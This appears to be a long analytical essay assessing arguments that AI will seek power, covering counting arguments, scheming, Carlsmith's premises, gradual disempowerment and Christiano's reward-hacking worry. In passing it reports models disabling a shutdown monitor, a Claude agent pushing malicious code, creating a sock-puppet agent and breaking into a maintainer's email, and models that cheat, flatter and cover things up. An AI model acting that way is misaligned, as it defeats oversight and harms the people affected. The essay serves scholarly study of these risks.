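Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle it, so that the same rewards go to different states. Each shuffled version is called a permutation. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that lead to separate sets of final states, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. The theorem shows that, whichever reward function we start with, the action leading to the larger set is best under at least as many permutations as the other action.

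In the proof, if a permutation favours the road with fewer options, swapping the reward of each state on that road with the reward of its copy on the other road produces a permutation that favours the road with more options. Different permutations stay different after the swap, so at least as many permutations favour the road with more options as favour the road with fewer.

The paper also defines a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

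$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. $E$ is the average over the reward functions we think possible.

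### Shutting down or staying on

Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and choose one of three other permanent outcomes. The four outcomes have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and 6 of them give the 10 to shutdown. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on, so it stays on in three quarters of the orders.

The result is the same if we draw the four rewards independently from any one continuous distribution, because each outcome is then equally likely to get the highest reward. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, staying on is best 99 times in 100. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, while staying on has a power of 0.75 with three other outcomes and 0.99 with 99.

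Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

Now suppose training favours some goals over others. It has a 90% chance of giving the agent a goal best served by shutdown, and otherwise the goal comes from the same random draw. Staying on is then best with probability $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$.

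| How the agent gets its goal | Staying on is best, with 3 other outcomes | Staying on is best, with 99 other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 75% | 99% |
| Training favours shutdown 90% of the time | 7.5% | 9.9% |

Adding 96 outcomes raises the probability by 24 percentage points under the random draw, but by only 2.4 points after training. A 7.5% chance that a superintelligence would rather stay on is still alarming, but the number comes almost entirely from the assumption about how well training works.

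Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think this may be hard. The theorem also covers only optimal behaviour by agents that can see the whole state of their world. Even for these agents, it doesn't guarantee that they will take the action that leads to more power. In one of the paper's examples, that action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3, but it is a detour and is optimal only a third of the time when rewards are random. Turner has since rejected counting arguments about what training will produce.

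### Counting sheep

Thorstad thinks the theorem proves too little for the classical argument, which needs agents to pursue power to the point of catastrophe, not just avoid shutdown. In Turner's sense of power, even an agent that wants to save the whales has more power when it is better able to save them. Turner's paper does suggest, but only as a conjecture, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

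In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of many connected states that an agent can enter and move between but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 297 states and the world outside offers three outcomes, a random reward function favours Dreamland 99 times in 100. By the theorem's logic, we could make most agents safe by adding enough of these harmless states.

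A sophisticated agent would presumably see that all the sheep are much the same. If 297 kinds of sheep-counting are really one outcome, we can't judge how attractive an option is by the number of states in a model. A defender could reply that outcomes in the outside world differ in more important ways, so more goals will depend on them. I find that reply plausible, but it rests on a judgement about what an AI is likely to care about.

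Thorstad also asks whether an agent with good values is lucky to have them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he gives those four acts, 18 of the 24 possible orders would rank a crime first. Yet he didn't have a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't have made it more likely. An AI's training may well be less reliable than his upbringing, but we would have to study the training to find out.

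### What would random desires favour?

Gallow grants the pessimist that a superintelligence has desires and that these are, in effect, drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks which choices such a superintelligence would tend to make.

For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. For example, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk. But Gallow finds that an agent whose desires are chosen at random is still more likely to choose some acts than others, and tends to favour those that leave less to chance.

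For example, suppose an agent can have prize A, prize B, or a coin toss between prizes C and D, and its utility for each prize is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which tends to fall near the middle. It is therefore the best option only about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% each for prize A and prize B.

Gallow also finds that agents tend to preserve their desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to choose acts that give them more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. An act that opens up more choices may also leave more to chance, and Gallow has no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision. Trying to take over the world is an extreme case, since it would open up an enormous number of choices if it worked but is also a huge gamble.

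One reader objected that Gallow's result about technology compares individual plans. A plan that starts with inventing something may be no more likely to be the best than a plan that doesn't, but if nine of the ten available plans start that way, the best one probably does too. Another reader pointed out that Gallow treats an agent's desires about different worlds as independent, but an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. Both objections are good, and they show that Gallow's results depend heavily on how we divide up the options and spread probability over desires. Gallow invited his critics to propose a better distribution.

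### More resources than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin challenges a claim that seems even harder to dispute, that resources help with almost any goal. He argues that an action helps only in comparison with some alternative. For example, a man called Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but this is no reason to fear him unless those are his only options.

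Likewise, an AI with almost any goal would do better with extreme resources than with none, but it will rarely face that choice. The argument for danger requires that extreme resources be better than moderate ones, and whether they are depends on the goal. A dollar will buy a stick of gum as surely as a million dollars will, and a person whose goal is to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich.

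Bostrom's example of the agent with the 32 paperclips partly answers the gum example. A machine that strictly maximises its chance of success might use the million dollars to check that the gum was really gum. Sharadin also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them, since the pursuit is difficult and can go badly wrong. That is a good reason for an ordinary agent to settle for less, but a weaker one for a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

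He accepts that open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, might make extreme resources useful. But to reach a general conclusion about superintelligence, Bostrom would have to show that most superintelligences would have such goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare such an AI to a country that seeks power but doesn't wipe out all its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them.

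### Would the same argument show that AI can't add?

The best-known dispute over counting concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to pursue its own. In a report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out what he calls the strict counting argument. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well just to get through training. There are more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

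Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody about neural networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. Networks trained on 992 of these problems learn to solve new ones too, but a counting argument would predict that they fail. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. If we chose at random from all the complete tables of answers that match the 992 training answers, the chosen table would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each remaining problem right. By this reasoning, a network should memorise its training problems and fail at almost everything else.

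Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained bad networks of this kind, which were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, ordinary training found a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data, surrounded by others that scored below 53%, when guessing would score 50%.

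Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for a die because its makers designed it to land on each face equally often. The probabilities also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we consider only whether an event happens or doesn't, the principle gives every event a 50% chance.

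Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further reason to think training won't produce one. Belrose and Pope answered that people once made the same hazy argument about memorisation, and that the evidence proved them wrong.

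Some readers thought this was unfair to the people who had worried about memorisation. Researchers put a lot of work into methods that avoid it, and their later success doesn't make the original worry unreasonable. The comparison also has a more serious weakness. We know that networks learn to add because we can test them on new problems, but such tests don't show that a model is honest, because a competent schemer would pass them too. The parody still shows that we can't infer scheming from a count.

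Carlsmith also pointed out that some arguments in his report don't rely on counting. For example, a model might pick up a long-term goal by accident during training and later work out that behaving well would protect that goal.

### What does training favour?

If training doesn't pick solutions at random, the next question is which solutions it favours. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, although they can represent far more bad solutions. John Miller and colleagues found that performance in training predicts performance on test data very well, even when the test data look fairly different from the training data.

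Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. Belrose and Pope take this as evidence against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour a lot in response to a subtle cue that it can escape. But this tendency can't be very strong in language models, since adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse what they do. Changing what OpenAI's o3 believed about its grader also had a large effect on whether it kept a promise.

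Others argue that a preference for simplicity would favour schemers, because a schemer can have a very simple goal, while a helpful model needs a complicated one. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is ambiguous. The length of a description depends on the language, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, so a goal that takes little code may not be simple for a network trained on human writing.

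They also doubt that an AI has a hidden goal to count. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at other small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection couldn't have made frogs aim at flies in particular, because aiming at black dots works equally well where most of them are flies. Belrose and Pope think there is no exact answer to what the frog "really" wants, and that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is reasonable as long as those situations resemble training. But when researchers moved the coin in the video game, the agent's behavior depended heavily on whether it had learned to seek coins or to run right.

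### What can we predict without knowing the goal?

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends what he calls a grain of truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power. He assumes we know only that an agent maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others. He counts one option as giving the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first, whatever the details of the probability distribution over its possible goals.

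Real choices are rarely that clear, because most options close off something that another leaves open. One of Tarsney's proofs uses a pair of options that no measure of power can rank for all such agents. With four outcomes, the pair looks like this:

- **Veto.** The agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/3.
- **Boost.** The agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/6.

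| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the veto because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent chooses the boost because it wants the one good outcome. We can't say which option an agent would choose by default without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

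The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could prefer another position to absolute power, and most would find near-absolute power almost as attractive. They might still decline to seek it if the attempt required large sacrifices or if they expected to do very well without it. Tarsney thinks the theory would predict much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power. The prediction is therefore strongest in the scenario Bostrom worried about most, where one system has no serious rivals.

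Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people and AIs want different things and won't give way, one side's gain in power can be the other's loss.

Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and a trained model's behavior can depend heavily on its particular goal. In Hudson's experiment, language models usually disabled the monitor that threatened to shut them down when their prompt gave them an ordinary goal, but almost never did when the prompt gave them Hudson's modified goal. They had the same opportunity to avoid shutdown in both cases, and someone counting possible goals would have predicted the same rate for both.

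## Which assumptions can be dropped while the argument still stands?

The assumptions behind the classical argument depend on one another, so dropping one affects the rest. For example, a machine can take its goal literally only if somebody has written the goal in words or code. Once training replaces the written goal, the machine has nothing to take literally, although an automatic grader still applies its scoring rule exactly as written. A single AI that overpowers everyone also has to be fairly unified, because it can't accomplish much if its parts keep blocking each other.

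An early mistake in an AI's goal does lasting harm only if the wrong goal lasts, and how long it must last depends on how fast the AI gains power. Suppose developers have a 5% chance each month of finding and correcting the mistake. The chance that it survives $n$ months is $0.95^n$, which is 86% after three months and 0.2% after ten years. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within months therefore needs to assume very little about goal stability, while someone who expects gradual progress needs to assume that the AI actively hides or protects its goal.

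The assumption that someone writes the AI's goal and the assumption about what a typical mind wants are closer to being alternatives. If we know that somebody has written "make paperclips" into a superintelligence, it doesn't matter what most possible minds want. That matters only when we can't tell what goal the AI has. The classical texts often didn't distinguish the case where the makers choose a goal and get it slightly wrong from the case where the goal could be almost anything.

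Goal preservation and self-improvement can conflict. An AI that wants to keep its goal, but doesn't know how to give that goal to a successor, has a reason not to build one. This does little to reduce the risk if the company that owns the AI trains the successor anyway.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to restate the argument in a way that took account of critics such as Shah, Drexler and Garfinkel. He avoided utility functions and put less weight than earlier writers on self-improvement or on one actor coming to dominate the world. His version has six premises about the period up to 2070:

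1. People will be able to build and afford AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. This AI will also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. It will be much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but still looks attractive enough to use.
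4. Some of the AI in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a written goal. It doesn't require a single AI either, because he adds up the effects of many systems in the fourth and fifth premises. It also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. He uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning and learning, and points out that a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

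He also concedes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. This weakens the comparison with other animals that Bostrom used to open his book. Chimpanzees are also much smarter than mice but don't control the fate of mice.

The premise about incentives now looks strong, because companies are already selling agents that plan. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which replaces a count of possible minds with a claim about engineering. To defend it, Carlsmith has to show that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that developers or their customers won't notice which ones are unsafe.

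Setting out the steps separately also makes the conclusion weaker. Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability of catastrophe by this route is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of catastrophe at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. His estimate multiplies the probabilities of six premises. If these were equal, each would have to be about 61% to give 5%, or 68% to give 10%. Someone can therefore think every premise is more likely than not and still expect to avoid catastrophe. Even a 5% risk of losing everything is alarming, but it is much lower than the risk implied by Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

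### Strange goals in place of written ones

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) keeps much more of the classical argument, but drops the assumptions that programmers write down the wrong goal and that the machine takes it literally. It argues instead that training would produce a superintelligence with strange goals that nobody chose, which it would pursue very effectively.

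They support this partly by comparing training to natural selection. Some critics think selective breeding is a better comparison, since a breeder chooses which traits to keep. Defenders reply that a dog breeder starts with an animal whose character is already well known, and can change it only so much.

Yudkowsky and Soares also kept the assumption of goal preservation. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the book's online supplement, they imagine training an AI not to resist modification and then making it smarter. They think it would very likely start resisting, because almost all goals, by "most reasonable measures", give an agent a reason to prevent changes to them. But this repeats the counting argument and applies it to an AI whose dispositions came from training.

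In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith called the book's argument an updated version of an older one, which held that an AI whose values weren't exactly right would create a world that people find worthless. The new version replaces "not exactly right" with "strange". Both versions assume that the AI will be able to reshape the world as it likes. Carlsmith agrees that nobody should trust current methods to produce a dictator of the universe, but thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which is a much lower standard.

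He compares a strange AI to an image classifier that mistakes a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus. The mistake shows that the classifier sees differently from people, but it may still work well on ordinary photographs. A strange AI will probably also do something odd in some unfamiliar situation. To predict a catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that it will be odd in the situations that matter, and in a way that leads it to seize power. A defender could answer that the first real chance to take over is an unfamiliar situation that nobody can safely test in advance. That is a good reason to distrust the tests, but we still wouldn't know what the AI would do.

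The argument doesn't need to assume that an AI is internally one mind, only that the parts controlling what it does are unified. Yudkowsky has become less attached to the idea of a single mind, at least for current systems. *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (Yudkowsky, 2026) suggests that the part of a model that chats and apologises isn't in charge of the part that writes code. Yudkowsky compares the chatting part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted good relations and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. This kind of disunity isn't reassuring, since the ambassador's good intentions didn't stop the army.

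### Losing control without a rogue AI

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a risk they called gradual disempowerment, which could arise without a unified agent or a final goal. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI can do nearly all of this better or more cheaply, that dependence disappears.

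A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Some oil-rich states already depend little on taxing their people, and many of these states are not very responsive to what their people want. Nobody has to plan this. Each company replaces its staff with AI to save money, each ministry does the same to keep up, and every AI may be doing exactly what its user asked.

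This argument depends mainly on social and political claims. Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why people who still have votes, property and excellent AI advisers would let humanity lose control. Their best answer is that a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind competitors that don't. That is plausible in business and war, but people have sometimes agreed to limit competition, as they did when they banned child labour. The owners of AI companies might also keep their influence while everyone else lost theirs. That would be terrible, but it would mean a few people dominating the rest, not humanity losing control.

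This argument may be sound even if everything Bostrom assumed about superintelligence is false. For the same reason, it can't support the classical argument. If it is sound, it shows that people could lose control of their future, but it gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to kill them for their atoms.

### High scores in place of real help

An AI takeover, as Christiano defines it, does not require a single system to dominate. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition, in which "AI systems pursuing goals" are in control and neither an ordinary citizen nor the US president could stop them. Christiano thought the chance of this within three years was roughly 50% if AI development continued as fast as possible.

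Christiano's explanation begins with training. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton see human feedback as a temporary fix, because it rewards an AI for getting high scores instead of for helping people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that Britain's AI Security Institute had given a difficult task. The agent put malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer got in the way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

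There is much better evidence for this premise than there ever was for the assumption that programmers would write an AI's utility function, since developers do train models on scores. But there is still a large gap between cheating to finish a task, as the Claude agent did, and taking over. An AI that wanted high scores above everything else might seize the grader and then defend it, but the agent's cheating doesn't show that it had that goal.

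In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu starts from much the same premise but draws a different conclusion. He blames training on imperfect measures, such as user approval and task completion, for models that cheat, flatter and cover things up. He proposes using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to well-defined areas such as legal work. If he is right, the fault calls for better engineering and narrower products. But companies earn a great deal from general agents, so the incentives in Carlsmith's second premise work against Acemoglu's remedy.

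In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he thinks better graders and fixes for known cheats will help for the next few generations of models, but he doubts they will be enough, and he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. That estimate brings back the assumption of a rapid intelligence explosion, which Carlsmith had tried to do without. A large part of Christiano's alarm depends on that assumption, because developers would have much longer to fix their graders if AI improved slowly.

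### What each restatement keeps

| Assumption | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares | Kulveit and colleagues | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unified agent | Dropped | Partly kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| One final goal, written in | Dropped | Replaced by strange trained goals | Dropped | Replaced by what training rewards |
| Goal taken literally | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Survives only in how graders score |
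| Goal kept during self-modification | Needed only until the AI has power | Kept | Dropped | Needed only until the AI has power |
| Intelligence on one scale | Replaced by a list of abilities | Not needed if AI is better at nearly everything | Not needed if AI is better or cheaper at most jobs | Not needed if AI is better at nearly everything |
| Typical of possible minds | Replaced by a claim about engineering | Partly kept | Dropped | Replaced by a claim about training |
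| **New burden** | Safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive | Strange goals lead to a takeover when it matters | People can't coordinate to keep their influence | Seeking high scores leads to a takeover before anyone fixes the scoring |

Every assumption has been dropped by somebody, but Yudkowsky and Soares, who are the most confident of catastrophe, also keep the most assumptions.

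### Did the conclusion come first?

One explanation for this rebuilding is that people believed in the danger for other reasons and found new arguments when the old ones failed. Garfinkel raised a related worry in 2020, in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He had at first found the classical arguments quite convincing but had come to doubt them. He found the newer ones more appealing, but many existed only as a couple of recent blog posts. If the whole case had depended on those posts, he said, he wouldn't have felt comfortable asking people to change careers or give millions of dollars, as many were already doing.

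People who replace the classical argument with a weaker one should become less confident that catastrophe will happen. Suppose someone starts with odds of catastrophe of 1 to 9, or 10%, and the classical argument persuades them to multiply those odds by 9, which makes the chance 50%. If they then give up that argument and find a new one that justifies multiplying by only 3, their odds should be 3 to 9, or 25%. Someone who stays at 50% needs to explain where the rest of their confidence comes from.

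The other explanation is that the old premises were simplifications of a sound idea. Carlsmith defends this view in a footnote to his 2021 report. He accepts that the arguments have shifted in some places, but says the basic idea has stayed much the same for him: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were problematic, they might have reasons to disempower people. He doesn't think this idea depends on a sudden leap in ability.

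Garfinkel has some sympathy with this. He compared the situation to a mathematical proof that doesn't work as written, though a reader may still see the intuition behind it and hope to fill the gap. In an online exchange after the interview, he said he thought the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis fell far short of establishing a high level of risk, but he didn't think either was wrong. He was more critical of the premise that AI ability would grow suddenly and in one place, which would be false if progress turned out to be gradual and widespread.

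In *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, which he presented to the AISafety.com Reading Group, Søren Elverlin thought Garfinkel was partly attacking arguments that nobody had made. He said several of them don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's published debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI would improve. He also complained that a spoken interview gives a critic too few precise references. Lempel, the interviewer, answered that Garfinkel had written some of his arguments down.

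Elverlin had a point, since Bostrom qualified or defended several premises that critics call unstated. But an argument can depend on a premise its author never wrote down, so Garfinkel's criticism can be right even where Bostrom's book doesn't state the premise being criticized.

### The 2026 quarrel over "AGI Ruin"

The same dispute came up again in 2026 over *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons for expecting disaster that Yudkowsky published in June 2022. A reviewer on the online forum LessWrong reassessed the list and still agreed with most of the points, but thought much of the argument depended on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". It was hard to say what would count as evidence against a claim about sufficiently powerful AI when every existing model might just be too weak.

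The reviewer thought Christiano's 2022 reply had held up better. Christiano expected developers to train AI on many short tasks, and he expected AI to become useful in research by working closely with people, well before it could do everything alone. Yudkowsky has said that one can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. The reviewer answered that other people had predicted the path quite well and disagreed with Yudkowsky about where the rocket would land.

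Several readers defended the list. One pointed out that Christiano had made mistakes too, including losing a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another argued that danger needn't rise in step with ability. A series of models might be harmless until one, only slightly more capable than the last, could fool its tests and tamper with the training of its successors. That is a serious possibility, and it would make a good safety record less reassuring, but it also means that nobody can cite the record as evidence for the list.

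Another exchange was about what the classical authors had predicted. One participant said that in about 2018 he had found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself to superintelligence within days or months, before anything comparable existed. People now told him that this had never been the prediction, only a possibility that hadn't been ruled out. Someone else cited a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky left the speed of progress open while stressing the need to prepare for the fastest case. It makes sense to prepare for that case, but we can't tell what will happen by default from the fact that nobody has ruled it out.

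The idea of a sound core fits Carlsmith best. He changed the premises, gave each one a probability and reached a much weaker conclusion, as one would expect from an honest repair. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they remained nearly certain of disaster while the main reason for expecting it changed from programmers writing goals badly to AI systems having goals that nobody wrote. But Yudkowsky was already warning in 2008 that a trained system might learn the wrong thing, so they didn't invent the newer reason after the older one failed. Even if someone did reach the conclusion first, the new argument could still be right, though there would be reason to check it more carefully, starting with the step from strange goals to a takeover.
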